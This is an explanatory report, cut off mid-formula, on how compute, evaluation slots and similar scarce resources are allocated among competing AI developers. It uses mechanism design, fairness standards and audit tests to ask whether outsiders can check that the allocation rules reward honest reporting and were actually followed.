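# Verifying how compute and evaluation access are allocated among competing AI developers

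## What is allocated among AI developers, and what trusting the allocation requires

AI developers depend on several resources that other organisations hand out in limited amounts. The largest is computing power, or compute, which is time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Developers also need outside evaluators to test their models or audit their practices, and they want places on the public platforms that compare models. Someone decides how much of each resource each developer gets and who goes first. Verifying an allocation means establishing from outside whether the rule for deciding is fair and whether the decider followed it. This is difficult because fairness depends partly on what each developer wants, which no outsider can observe. The theory comes mostly from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for people who each know something the others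 do not. Many of the checks come from cryptography and auditing.

Commercial suppliers and public programmes are both short of compute. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2026 that the company's cloud division had largely sold out its capacity through 2027, according to CNA's *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says*. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore*, citing Reuters, reports that partners of the chip company Nvidia heard they might receive 5 to 10 percent of what they had requested of the RTX PRO 5500, a card that Nvidia can legally sell in China. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, rejects some applications because it cannot meet demand, its head of infrastructure said in The Standard's *EU orders AI supercomputer from Bull as demand exceeds capacity*. The British government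 has promised to expand its public supercomputing programme to twenty times its 2025 size by 2030. Salmon (2026), *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, discusses this plan alongside the first official evaluation of the programme.

Testing capacity is smaller and less well documented. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Department of Commerce, has agreements with five developers and had run just over 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. An independent evaluation team that spends a month on one developer's model cannot spend that month on a rival's. In 2025, critics complained that a few developers had been given far more private testing than the rest on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes.

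The applicants compete with one another, and often with the supplier too. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" in the filing for its stock market listing and warns that they could favour their own models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic has nonetheless committed at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Google and Microsoft also design their own chips while running Nvidia's newest racks in their data centres, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Nvidia therefore also divides a scarce product among customers who compete with it.

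Compute is easier to ration by rule than most inputs to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas a chip's owner can keep others from using it, and chips can be counted and their performance measured. An evaluator's time can also be withheld and measured. Yet much commercial compute is still allocated by private negotiation. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, describes an Anthropic co-founder visiting xAI's offices in March 2026 to arrange a rental. Anthropic also approached Meta, which debated whether to part with any chips and decided against it for the time being. An outsider can verify an allocation only if its rule was published in advance,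 and Meta never announced one. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* sets out a simple rule under which small firms, startups and beginners get access in order of arrival, within two working days.

### Mechanisms, reports and honesty

A mechanism, or "rule" for short, is a procedure that turns participants' reports into an allocation and, in some cases, payments. The operator is whoever runs the mechanism, whether a cloud provider, a government institute, a test platform or a clearing house between them. A report is what a participant submits, such as a bid in dollars, a ranking of test dates or a request for a number of chips. A developer's preferences, which only it knows, are what it actually wants and how much it values it. Economists also call these preferences the developer's type.

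A carelessly chosen allocation rule will lead developers to misreport their needs. Suppose a cloud company has 100 racks to rent out and cuts every request by the same proportion. Developers A, B and C need 80, 60 and 60 racks, 200 in all, so honest requests bring them 40, 30 and 30. If A asks for 160 instead, the total rises to 280 and A's share to about 57, while B and C drop to about 21 each. B and C then have a strong reason to inflate their own requests next time. After a few rounds, the requests contain almost no information about need.

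Chip buyers may be padding their orders, though the public figures cannot settle whether they are. Free Press Journal puts Chinese orders for the RTX PRO 5500 above 6 million cards, against a worldwide output for 2027 of at most 3 million. Stockton later reported, in *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, that buyers would receive roughly 1 percent of their orders over the next few months. A buyer who expects a tenth of what it asks for has a motive to ask for ten times what it needs, but the orders may equally well reflect real demand for one of the few powerful Nvidia products that Chinese firms can obtain. The Wall Street Journal found that some AI companies sign contracts for more capacity than they need. Hindustan Times presents this as a hedge against unreliable supply, which would look the same as padding in the order book.

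Mechanism designers look for rules under which padding does not pay. A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting serves each participant best, given the assumptions stated, one of which may be that the others are honest too. It is strategy-proof if honesty is best whatever the others report. (Usage varies: Brânzei and Procaccia (2014), in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, treat the two terms as synonyms.) Milionis and Pires (2026), in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, give the strong version in symbols. Participant i has a private value v for each unit of the good, submits a bid b, receives an allocation x and makes a payment p, so that its gain is

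u = v·x − p.

The mechanism is strategy-proof if every participant gains at least as much from bidding its true value v as from any other bid b, whatever the others bid. That last condition is demanding, but it means a developer does not need to guess its rivals' bids.

### Three rules under which honesty pays

The standard example with money is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a cloud company offers one block of compute, which developer A values at $10 million, B at $8 million and C at $5 million. If all three bid honestly, A wins, pays $8 million and gains $2 million.

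None of them could do better by misreporting its value. A wins and pays 8 with any bid above 8, so bidding 9 or 50 changes nothing for A, while a bid below 8 would lose it the block and the gain of 2. B could win only by bidding above 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 8 to it, a loss of 2. C would lose 5 in the same way. The same holds for other numbers, because the price each bidder faces is the highest of the others' bids, and its own bid determines only whether it buys at that price. An honest bid makes it buy exactly when the price is below its value.

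The payment of 8 also follows from a general result of the economist Roger Myerson, which Milionis and Pires restate. An allocation rule can form part of a strategy-proof mechanism if and only if a participant who raises its bid, while the others hold theirs fixed, never receives less. Once the designer also requires that a bid of zero costs nothing, the payment is

p(b) = ∫ s dx(s), taken from 0 to the bid b,

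where x(s) is what the participant would receive if it bid s. In words: for every jump in the allocation on the way up to the bid, the participant pays the size of the jump times the bid at which it occurs. With B at 8 and C at 5, A receives nothing below a bid of 8 and the whole block above it. There is one jump, of size 1, at 8, and the payment is 8. If bids can take any value, no other payment will do, so an auction that gives the block to the highest bidder but charges that bidder its own bid cannot be strategy-proof.

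Many of these resources, such as the time of a government institute's testers, are not sold, so they need allocation rules that work without payments. The simplest is serial choice, in which participants choose in a fixed order and each takes what it likes best from what remains. Suppose three evaluation slots (limited units of an evaluator's or platform's time) fall in March, April and May, and the order is B, C, A. B takes March, C takes April, and A is left with May. A could not have done better by misreporting its preferences, because a developer's report affects only which of the remaining slots it gets, not which slots remain. Disputes are therefore likely to be about the order, since whoever controls it largely controls the result. An operator can draw the order by lot or set it by a published criterion.

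Deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, suits cases where each place has its own ranking of the applicants. Applicants propose to the place they like best. Each place provisionally keeps the best proposals so far and rejects the rest, and rejected applicants propose to the next place on their lists until nobody has a proposal left to make. Suppose evaluators X and Y have one slot each. A and B prefer X, and C prefers Y. X's published priorities are B, A, C, and Y's are A, C, B. In the first round, X keeps B and rejects A, while Y keeps C. A then proposes to Y, which prefers A and drops C. C proposes to X, is rejected, and gets no slot. If Y's acceptance of C had been final, A would have ended up with nothing and would have done better to pretend that Y was its first choice. Because acceptances stay provisional until the end, A loses nothing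 by trying X first, and the procedure is strategy-proof for applicants. Places can still sometimes gain by misstating their own rankings, so it matters that a published rule sets the priorities and that evaluators do not make them up as they go.

### From honest reports to a checkable outcome

Whether an outsider can rely on any of these rules comes down to four conditions.

1. The rule rewards honest reports.
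2. Developers want only what the rule assumes they want, and each acts on its own.
3. The operator runs the rule that it announced.
4. The facts that enter the rule are true, and developers who lie about them pay a penalty.

If all four hold, an auditor can use the developers' reports in place of their true preferences to check whether the outcome is fair. Let θ be the developers' true preferences and f the true facts about them, such as their size or existing stock of chips. Let r be the preferences they report and g the facts they declare. The operator announces a rule M and publishes an outcome o. An auditor with full access to the records sees r, g and o, but never θ. Developers who have the assumed aims, act singly and face a rule that rewards honesty will report r = θ. Checks and penalties make g = f. A faithful operator delivers o = M(r, g). Hence o = M(θ, f), and any fairness test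 that requires θ and f can use r and g instead. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether the compute block went to the developer that valued it most can confirm from the bids of 10, 8 and 5 that it did.

The auditor can therefore examine the allocation rule without seeing B's true preferences. Everything relevant about the rule is in writing, and if honest reporting is in B's interest under that rule, the auditor can infer that B reported honestly. Proving that B values the block at 8 would require reading B's internal plans, which B might have written for the auditor to see.

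Strategy-proofness guarantees that honesty is never worse than lying, but some lies are equally good. For example, A would get the same block at the same price with a bid of 50. Equating r with θ therefore also requires assuming that a developer with nothing to gain from lying tells the truth. Developers must also believe that the rule is what it is claimed to be. Brânzei and Procaccia ask why they would believe this, and observe that the usual theory assumes that they do.

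If any one of the four conditions fails, the records can look perfect while the conclusion is false. For example, a rule under which the winner pays its own bid does not reward honesty. Developer A values the block at 10 and would gain nothing by winning it with a bid of 10, so it bids lower, near its guess of the next-highest offer. A guesses that B, which values the block at 8, will offer 6, and bids 7. B offers 7.5 and wins. The auditor finds that the highest bid won, as announced, but cannot tell that A valued the block more. Brânzei and Procaccia make the general point that a mechanism that maximises total welfare on false inputs maximises it for the wrong preferences.

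Suppose next that the auction uses the second-price rule, but B also wants its rival to have less money. By bidding 9 instead of 8, B makes A pay a million dollars more, at no cost to itself as long as A's value stays above 9. Or suppose that A and B collude. B doesn't bid, A pays C's bid of 5 instead of 8, and the two have 3 million dollars to share. The auction is still strategy-proof by the textbook definition, which considers a single participant who cares only about its own block and its own payment. Among companies that compete for the same customers, that is probably the weakest assumption.

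Honest bids also don't protect bidders from the operator, who could invent a second bid of 9.9 and charge A that much. An operator can also depart from procedure without forgery or even secrecy. Google has a formal process for dividing compute among its own projects, but its co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides it in favour of work he thinks important, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Wall Street Journal reporters in Hindustan Times. Google may divide its own compute as it likes, but a team that relied on the written process when stating its needs would have been wrong about how Google decides, and so would an outside auditor who had only the document.

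The condition about facts covers false claims that no payment rule can prevent. EuroHPC's queue for small firms admits applicants by arrival time and company size, so their preferences hardly matter. A large developer that applied through a small subsidiary would gain from the pretence even if EuroHPC ran the queue scrupulously. Outsiders can often check such claims against records, which nobody can do with a preference, but checking costs money, and it deters lying only if liars lose something when caught.

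Even when all four conditions are met, the choice of fairness test is still unsettled. A wins the auction because it would pay the most, and a developer may be able to pay the most because its backers are rich. An auditor could confirm every step of a long series of such sales, and A could still end up owning all the compute.

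## Fair shares of compute and evaluation time, and which fairness claims can be checked

An auction gives compute to whoever will pay the most. Most other fairness standards ignore the ability to pay, and five of them recur in research on allocation. The table defines each one and lists what an auditor needs to check a single allocation against it.

| Standard | Requirement | What the auditor needs |
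|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of equals | Developers with identical reports and equal priority get identical shares, or identical chances of each slot | The rule |
| Envy-freeness | No developer prefers another's share to its own | The shares or chances, and preferences |
| Guaranteed minimum share | With n developers, each does at least as well as it would with 1/n of every resource | The shares, and what each developer can do with them |
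| Respect for published priorities | No developer prefers a slot that went to a developer with lower priority for it | The outcome, the priorities and preferences |
| Efficiency | No other allocation would make one developer better off and none worse off | The outcome and everyone's full preferences |

Where the table mentions preferences, the auditor can see only the preferences that developers report. Economists can often prove that a rule meets a standard whatever developers report. With such a proof, an auditor needs only evidence that the operator followed the rule. But the proof covers reported preferences, which can stand in for true ones only if the rule rewards honest reporting.

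Equal treatment of equals is the easiest standard to check and probably the weakest. Basteck and Ehlers (2026), in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment*, define it for lotteries: if developers i and j submit the same ranking, then p(i,o) = p(j,o) for every object o, where p(i,o) is the probability that i gets o. This can be checked from the text of the rule but not from the result of one draw, since a fair lottery between two identical developers may give March to one and nothing to the other. The proportional cut of the 100 racks satisfies the standard because equal requests bring equal shares, yet B could get twice as much as C, with the same need, by asking for twice as much.

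Envy-freeness is stronger than equal treatment and implies it. For lotteries, it requires that for every slot x, developer i is at least as likely to get x or something it likes better under its own lottery as under developer j's. Respect for priorities allows some envy. Okumura (2026), in *A Simple Method for School Choice Lotteries*, calls envy justified when a student prefers another student's school and has higher priority there. In the earlier example with evaluators X and Y, C wanted the slot at Y that went to A, but Y's published priorities put A above C, so C's envy was not justified. To check such a complaint, an auditor needs only the complainant's ranking, the priorities and the outcome.

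Efficiency requires the most information to verify, though part of it is easy to check. An auditor can look at whether a slot stayed empty while a developer that would have accepted it received none. As Basteck and Ehlers point out, this requires only a list of the slots each developer would accept, not a ranking of them.

### Sharing a computing cluster

Jobs on a computing cluster need processors, memory and other resources together, so "an equal share" has no obvious meaning. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes giving every developer the same fraction of its dominant resource, and making that fraction as large as supplies allow. A developer's dominant resource is the one its tasks need most of, measured as a fraction of the total supply.

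Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, work through the standard example. A cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, so B's is processors. If A runs y tasks and B runs z, then

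y + 3z ≤ 9 (processors)
4y + z ≤ 18 (memory)
2y/9 = z/3 (equal dominant shares).

The last line gives z = 2y/3. The processors then run out when 3y = 9, so A runs 3 tasks and B runs 2. A holds 3 processors and 12 GB, B holds 6 processors and 2 GB, and each has two thirds of its dominant resource. Four gigabytes stay idle because no processors are left to use them.

The example illustrates three of the rule's four proved properties. The rule is efficient, because neither developer can run more tasks without the other running fewer. It guarantees a minimum share, because each developer can run at least as many tasks as it could with half the cluster, which would be 2.25 for A and 1.5 for B. It is envy-free, because A could run only half a task with B's bundle, and B could run only one with A's. An auditor who counted only processors would see that A holds a third of them and wrongly conclude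 that it gets less than its minimum share, when its tasks need no more.

The fourth property is strategy-proofness, which means that a developer cannot gain by misreporting its needs. Suppose B claims to need 4 processors per task. It still gets 6 processors but only 1.5 GB, enough for one and a half of its real tasks. In general, a false report that lowers the common fraction leaves the developer that made it with no more of its dominant resource than before. A false report that raises the fraction gives everyone else more of the resource that had run out, so less of it remains for that developer.

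These proofs assume that each developer needs resources in fixed proportions and that tasks are divisible, so a developer with half the resources for a task gets half the task's value. Training runs fit the first assumption fairly well because processors and memory come bundled in racks, although engineers can save memory by doing extra computation. The second assumption is more doubtful. A developer can sometimes train on half the chips for twice as long, but only if the model still fits in memory and the developer can wait. A run that stops halfway leaves a half-trained model, and one that finishes long after a rival's may be worth little.

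If a run is all or nothing, no rule can have all four properties. Parkes and colleagues prove that with indivisible tasks no rule can combine efficiency, a guaranteed minimum share and strategy-proofness, and their argument can be shown with an example. Suppose A and B share 100 racks and each needs 51 for its run, with no use for fewer. An efficient rule lets one of them run, say A. B can now claim to need only 50. Since an equal split would be enough for the run B describes, the guaranteed minimum share entitles B to at least 50 racks. A cannot use the other 50, but B appears able to start a second run on them, so an efficient rule gives B those too. B gains by misreporting its needs, because it gets all 100 racks and can train the model it wanted from the start.

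Dominant Resource Fairness keeps the other three properties in this setting but loses efficiency. If A's runs need 10 racks and B's need 40, it gives each developer 50, and B leaves 10 idle that A could have used. Parkes and colleagues offer an alternative that allocates resources for one complete run at a time, each time keeping the largest share that anyone holds as small as possible. Their rule is efficient and guarantees the minimum share, but developers can gain by misreporting their needs. For an operator who wants outsiders to be able to check the allocation, some idle racks are the smaller loss, because an auditor can't take developers' reports as evidence of need when they can gain by misreporting.

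Bonald and Roberts (2014), however, argue in *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance* that strategy-proofness matters little when jobs come and go at random. They prefer proportional fairness, which maximises the product of the developers' task counts. In the cluster example, this gives A about 4.1 tasks and B about 1.6, and leaves nothing idle. But B could then raise its count to 1.8 by claiming that each task needs 2 GB instead of 1. Bonald and Roberts's argument may well hold for thousands of small experiments on a shared cluster, but it is less convincing for a handful of enormous training runs whose owners have months to plan their requests.

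An operator could also measure what developers use instead of asking them. The slides *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, describe a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy enough, for instance 80 percent of the time. Some users ran empty loops to reach the threshold, and a developer could do the same to hoard compute.

### Evaluation slots without payments

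An evaluation slot is indivisible too, and if several developers want the same one, only a lottery can treat them equally. The simplest is random serial dictatorship (RSD), in which the operator draws lots to decide the order in which developers choose. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, note that it is strategy-proof, that it treats equals equally, and that every assignment it can produce is efficient.

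Yet the lottery as a whole can be inefficient even when every possible result is efficient. Suppose A and B rank four slots March, April, May, June, while C and D rank them April, March, May, June. Under random serial choice, A gets March with probability 5/12 and April with probability 1/12, the latter only when B chooses first and A second. Likewise, C gets April with probability 5/12 and March with probability 1/12. Before the draw, A and C would both gain by trading A's 1/12 chance of April for C's 1/12 chance of March, even though after the draw no swap would benefit everyone involved.

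The probabilistic serial rule removes this loss. It treats each slot as a stock of probability. All developers draw on their favourite slot at the same speed, and when a slot runs out, its users move to the next available one on their lists, until each developer has collected a total of 1. The amount a developer collects from a slot is its chance of getting that slot, and the operator then holds a lottery over complete assignments that gives every developer these chances. In the example, A and B each get a 1/2 chance of March, C and D each get a 1/2 chance of April, and all four get a 1/4 chance of May and a 1/4 chance of June. Each developer's chance of its first choice rises by 1/12, its chance of its second choice falls by 1/12, and its chances of May and June stay the same.

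The result is envy-free and ordinally efficient. Ordinal efficiency means that no other lottery could raise any developer's chance of getting its first choice, or one of its first two, and so on down the list, without lowering one of these chances for some developer. *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001), which introduced the probabilistic serial rule, also proved that with four or more participants, no rule can be ordinally efficient and strategy-proof while treating equals equally. Random serial choice is not ordinally efficient, and the probabilistic serial rule is not strategy-proof.

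A small change to the example shows how a developer can gain by lying. Suppose C's and D's models will not be ready in March, so both rank the slots April, May, June, March. If everyone is honest, A still has a 1/2 chance of March and a 1/4 chance each of May and June. Now suppose A pretends to prefer April to March. A, C and D use up April in a third of the time, and C and D move on to May. A returns to March, where only B has been drawing, and A and B split the remaining two-thirds. A ends up with a 1/3 chance of April and a 1/3 chance of March, so its chance of getting one of its two real favourites rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If March is worth 10 to A, April 9 and the other months nothing, the lie raises A's expected value from 5 to about 6.3.

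The outcome is envy-free by the rankings on file, as the theorem guarantees, so the auditor would certify it. But B now has a 2/3 chance of March and the same chances of May and June as A, so by A's true ranking B's lottery is better than A's own. Under random serial choice, A has no reason to misreport its ranking, and an auditor who has the drawn order and the rankings can recompute every slot by hand. Random serial choice is therefore the better rule where outsiders must check the result, even though it guarantees less.

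Other combinations of properties are also impossible. *Fairness and Efficiency* (2014) shows that no strategy-proof rule can be envy-free and always produce efficient assignments, and that none can combine ordinal efficiency with a minimum share equal to an even division. *A characterization of strategy-proof probabilistic assignment rules* (2025) cites a similar result for developers who start with guaranteed chances of particular slots. With at least four developers and four slots, no strategy-proof and efficient rule can ensure that each developer ends up at least as well off as it started.

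Basteck and Ehlers quantify part of the loss. Suppose four developers compete for slots in March, April and May, and each would accept only two of them: A prefers March to May, B prefers April to May, and C and D prefer April to March. Of the 24 possible orders of choosing, 4 leave May empty and another 4 leave A without a slot. So A goes without a slot with probability 1/6, and May, which A would have accepted, goes unused with the same probability. Any rule with the three attractions of random serial choice must waste at least this much for some set of rankings. With four developers or three slots, random serial choice never wastes more.

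The conflict disappears in one case that evaluators may face, where every developer prefers earlier slots to later ones and developers differ only in the date after which testing is useless to them. *A simple random assignment problem with a unique solution* (Moulin and Bogomolnaia, 2002) proves that the probabilistic serial rule is both strategy-proof and ordinally efficient in this case. But once developers may be indifferent between some of the acceptable slots, every ordinally efficient rule that treats equals equally again rewards some lies, according to *A Note on the Assignment Problem with Uniform Preferences* (Sethuraman and Ye, 2014).

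Another approach combines payments with later checks. *Mechanisms for Fair Allocation Problems* (Greco and Scarcello, 2012) uses the example of Italy's national research assessment, in which researchers scored their own publications and an agency then independently scored the ones submitted. If, before settling payments, the operator can verify the declared value of everything it has allocated, a rule can be truthful, efficient and envy-free, with payments that sum to zero. The rule does not need to punish participants whose declarations turn out to be wrong. However, an evaluator could hardly verify how much an earlier test date was worth to a developer.

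A list of properties does not identify a single rule, either. With three developers and three slots, random serial choice is the only rule with its three attractive properties. With larger numbers it is usually not the only one, and Ben Zaquen and Holzman work out exactly when it is. With at least five developers and five slots, other rules always have these properties too. An operator that promises "an efficient, honest and equal lottery" has therefore not specified which lottery it will run.

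### One developer with nine models

All these standards require a list of participants, and whether that list contains developers or models can decide the result. Suppose an evaluator has two slots. A large developer asks for tests of nine models, and a small one asks for a test of its only model. If developers are treated equally, each gets one slot, so the small developer's model is certain to be tested and each of the large developer's models has a 1/9 chance. If models are treated equally, the evaluator draws two of the ten at random. Each model then has a 1/5 chance, so the large developer gets 1.8 slots on average and the small one gets 0.2.

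Both lotteries treat equals equally, but one treats models as the equals and the other treats developers as the equals. Chatbot Arena's claim to equal treatment likewise means little unless we know what is being counted. Envy-freeness doesn't settle which to count, because the small developer envies the large one if the lottery counts models, and each of the large developer's nine models has a worse chance than the small developer's only model if it counts developers. Okumura's definition also leaves the grouping open, since two students with the same preferences and priorities may still belong to different groups of equals, for example because one is from a minority.

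Dominant Resource Fairness also has a weighted version, in which each participant has a publicly known weight. Parkes and colleagues take this weight to reflect what the participant contributed to the common pool, but they prove the four properties for any weights the operator supplies, after restating envy-freeness and the minimum share relative to those weights. If the large developer gets 1.8 slots and the small one gets 0.2, the division counts as fair under weights of 9 to 1, because 0.2 is a ninth of 1.8, but unfair under equal weights.

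Evaluation time can reasonably be shared out by model or by developer. People who use a model face its risks however many others its maker has, which favours counting models. But a developer could then gain a larger share by submitting slightly different versions of one model. An evaluator concerned mainly with danger might reject both counts and test the most capable models first. The choice depends on what the testing is for, so an auditor cannot settle it from the records. The auditor can check whether the operator published its unit of counting before the applications arrived, when it did not yet know whom the choice would favour.

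## Testing whether a rule rewards honesty without seeing anyone's preferences

An auditor who judges fairness from developers' reports relies on the rule to make honest reporting worthwhile. The auditor can test this without knowing what any developer wants. A strategy-proof rule must make honesty best for every preference a developer could have, including the real ones, so a single invented counterexample is enough to show that a rule is not strategy-proof. A counterexample consists of a value that a developer might have, a set of bids that the others might make, and a false bid that brings the developer more than its honest one. In the invented case of developers A, B and C, the request for 160 racks is such a counterexample to the proportional cut.

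When a developer's preference is a single number, such as its value for a rack, Myerson's result shortens the search. The auditor has to confirm that no developer's allocation falls when it alone raises its bid, and that each payment matches the jumps in the allocation. The first check doesn't cover developers raising their bids together. In an example from Milionis and Pires, two developers can each bid low or high. Both get a slot if both bid low, only the high bidder gets one if their bids differ, and neither gets one if both bid high. Both lose their slots if they go from low to high together, but the rule passes the first check because neither ever loses a slot by raising its bid while the other's stays the same.

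A rule proven to reward honesty may still need testing, because the proof may not cover the version the operator runs. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price auction to many goods. It chooses the allocation with the highest total value and charges each winner the value that the others lose because of its presence. Finding that allocation can take too much computation, so operators use shortcuts. According to *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (2019), VCG is no longer incentive compatible when they do.

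Suppose a cloud company has 100 racks. Developer A wants 60 and values them at $9 million, while B and C each want 50 and value them at $7 million. The best allocation serves B and C, for a total value of $14 million. A simple shortcut that serves the highest value per rack first picks A instead, which leaves too few racks for B or C. The VCG formula then charges A the $14 million that B and C would have gained without it, which is $5 million more than A's racks are worth to it. A would have done better to bid $8 million instead of its true value and lose.

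### Testing a rule from the outside

Some operators will not publish their rule, and others run software that is too complicated to read. An auditor who can submit invented bids and see the resulting allocations can still test the rule. Milionis and Pires designed a procedure for this:

1. Pick one developer at random.
2. Draw bids for all the other developers at random and hold them fixed.
3. Choose a lower and a higher bid for the selected developer, and query the rule for the allocation under each.
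4. If the higher bid brings less, reject the rule. Otherwise, start again with a fresh draw.

The auditor's chance of finding a violation depends heavily on the distance between the two bids. Suppose that, with the other bids fixed, a developer gets one rack for any bid from 0 to 50 and none for a bid from 51 to 100. About half of these allocations would have to change to satisfy Myerson's condition, but if the auditor compares only neighbouring bids, just one pair in a hundred shows the drop. Suppose instead that the allocation rises with the bid, except that each even bid has swapped allocations with the odd bid above it. About half of the allocations would again have to change, but an auditor who picks two bids at random will find a drop only about once in a hundred tries. Milionis and Pires therefore draw pairs using a method, published in 1999, that mixes short and long distances.

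Let n be the number of developers and m the highest possible bid, in whole units. A bid profile is a complete set of bids, one from each developer. A rule is ε-far from Myerson's condition if at least a share ε of all bid profiles would need a different allocation before the rule satisfied it. The test requires a number of queries of the order of

n · log(m) / ε.

It never rejects a rule that satisfies the condition, and it rejects an ε-far rule with a probability of at least 86 percent.

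With 5 developers, bids from 0 to 100 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 5 × 6.64 / 0.05, or about 665 queries, times a constant that Milionis and Pires leave unspecified. There are 101⁵ bid profiles, about 10.5 billion. A computer could check them all for a simple auction, but if the operator's scheduling program took a second to work out each allocation, the full check would take more than 300 years. The test would take less than a day even if the constant were 100.

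Milionis and Pires prove that no test can do much better, since the number of queries must grow roughly in proportion to n/ε even if the auditor chooses each query in light of previous answers and accepts an occasional false alarm. Ruling out every violation takes far more queries. If n developers can each bid only yes or no, there are 2ⁿ profiles, and finding a single bad one takes on the order of 2ⁿ queries, or about a billion for 30 developers. An auditor with limited queries can therefore certify that violations are rare, but not that there are none.

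Records of past allocations are a poor substitute for these queries. Suppose A won a block with a bid of 9 in March and lost one with a bid of 10 in April. If the other bids changed in between, a sound rule may have produced both results. To prove a violation, the auditor needs two rounds in which only one developer's bid differs, and real markets rarely produce them.

The allocation test also misses faulty payments. It would pass both an auction in which the winner pays its own bid and the rack auction with the shortcut, because in each a higher bid never brings a smaller allocation. Milionis and Pires therefore add a test of prices. It holds the other bids fixed, finds the bids at which one developer's allocation jumps, computes the payments those jumps imply, and compares them with what the operator charges. In the rack auction, A's allocation jumps from 0 to 60 racks at a bid of 8.4,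 where its value per rack overtakes B's and C's, so A should pay 8.4. The VCG formula charges 14, so the rule fails. An operator who charged 8.4 could keep the shortcut, and A would gain 0.6 by bidding honestly.

Passing the allocation test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test counts all bid profiles equally while real bids cluster. If all five developers always bid between 80 and 100, their bids cover only about 0.04 percent of possible profiles, so a rule could be wrong in every auction that takes place and still count as very close to strategy-proof. To catch this, the auditor would need to set ε near 0.0004, which raises the number of queries from 665 to about 85,000, times the constant. The price test avoids the problem by weighting profiles by how often they occur, but it requires data on how each developer bids given the others' bids.

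Closeness to a strategy-proof rule also doesn't limit how much a liar can gain. Milionis and Pires note that a rule may be one price correction away from strategy-proof and still offer a large gain at that one point, while a rule that differs from every strategy-proof rule almost everywhere may offer only tiny gains. The operator could also answer the auditor's queries with one program and serve its customers with another, and ruling this out requires cryptographic proof.

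### Checking a rule whose text is public

An auditor who can read the rule can sometimes prove that it is strategy-proof. Brânzei and Procaccia do this for rules that choose one point on a line. Their example is the location of a public facility, but the same mathematics applies to an evaluator that must set a single date for a joint round of tests, when each developer wants the date as close as possible to its own release. Suppose A, B and C prefer days 10, 20 and 30, so that the average and the median are both day 20. If the evaluator uses the average, C can report day 60 and move the date to day 30. If the evaluator uses the median, C cannot bring the date any closer to day 30, because a report above 20 leaves the median unchanged and a report below 20 makes it earlier.

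The auditor needs the rule written as a decision tree. Each branching point compares two developers' reports, and each endpoint, or leaf, sets the date as a weighted average of the reports. For every developer and every pair of leaves, the verification program checks whether there are dates for which the developer, by changing only its own report, could move the outcome from one leaf to the other and end up closer to the date it truly wants. (The two leaves may be the same, as with the average, whose tree has only one.) These conditions are linear inequalities with the dates as unknowns, so linear programming, a standard technique, will either find a solution or prove that none exists. A solution is a specific example of a lie that would benefit the developer. If no pair of leaves has a solution, the rule is strategy-proof for all possible dates, including the real ones, which the auditor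 has never seen.

A median of three reports needs six leaves, which gives 36 ordered pairs of leaves. The check runs one small linear program for each developer, each pair, and each of the four combinations of which side of the date the developer is on before and after its lie. With three developers, that makes 432 programs.

A verification program cannot safely skip any leaf. For example, a long rule might follow A's preferred date in every leaf but one, where it uses the average. Some developers could gain by lying in that leaf, and a program that skipped it would not detect this. Large trees are therefore slow to verify, and the tree for an exact median grows exponentially with the number of developers.

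Brânzei and Procaccia calculate what an operator gives up by keeping the tree small enough to verify quickly. They measure the total distance between the chosen date and the dates that developers want, which the median minimises. Without randomness, a small strategy-proof tree can produce a total on the order of n/log n times the minimum, because its shortest branches depend on very few developers' dates. With randomness, a small tree can bring the expected total within any small margin of the minimum, such as 1 percent. Even picking one developer at random and using its date keeps the expected total below twice the minimum.

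With only a few developers, an operator may not have to give up anything. Ignoring ties, five dates can be ordered in only 120 ways, so a tree with 120 leaves can compute the exact median. An ordinary computer can solve the resulting 288,000 small programs.

For randomised rules, the method verifies that honesty would be best even for a developer that knew the result of the draw in advance. Random serial choice meets this standard because honesty is best under every possible order of choosing. Some other lotteries make honesty best only on average over the draw. Brânzei and Procaccia know of no efficient way to verify this weaker standard and believe none exists, so operators have a reason to prefer lotteries that meet the stronger one.

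### Estimating the gain from lying

Many rules in use are not strategy-proof. In *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019) note that the winner pays its own bid in most real-world auctions, and that nearly all auctions of bundles of goods can be manipulated. An auditor of such a rule can still estimate how much a developer could gain by lying. If the gain is a few thousand dollars on a block worth $10 million, the reports are probably close to honest.

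Balcan and colleagues start from N records of what the other participants truly wanted. For each value v that a developer might have and each bid b that it might submit, they work out how much more b would have brought than an honest bid, averaged over the records. The estimate is the largest such average:

γ = max over v and b of (1/N) Σ [u(v, b, sⱼ) − u(v, v, sⱼ)],

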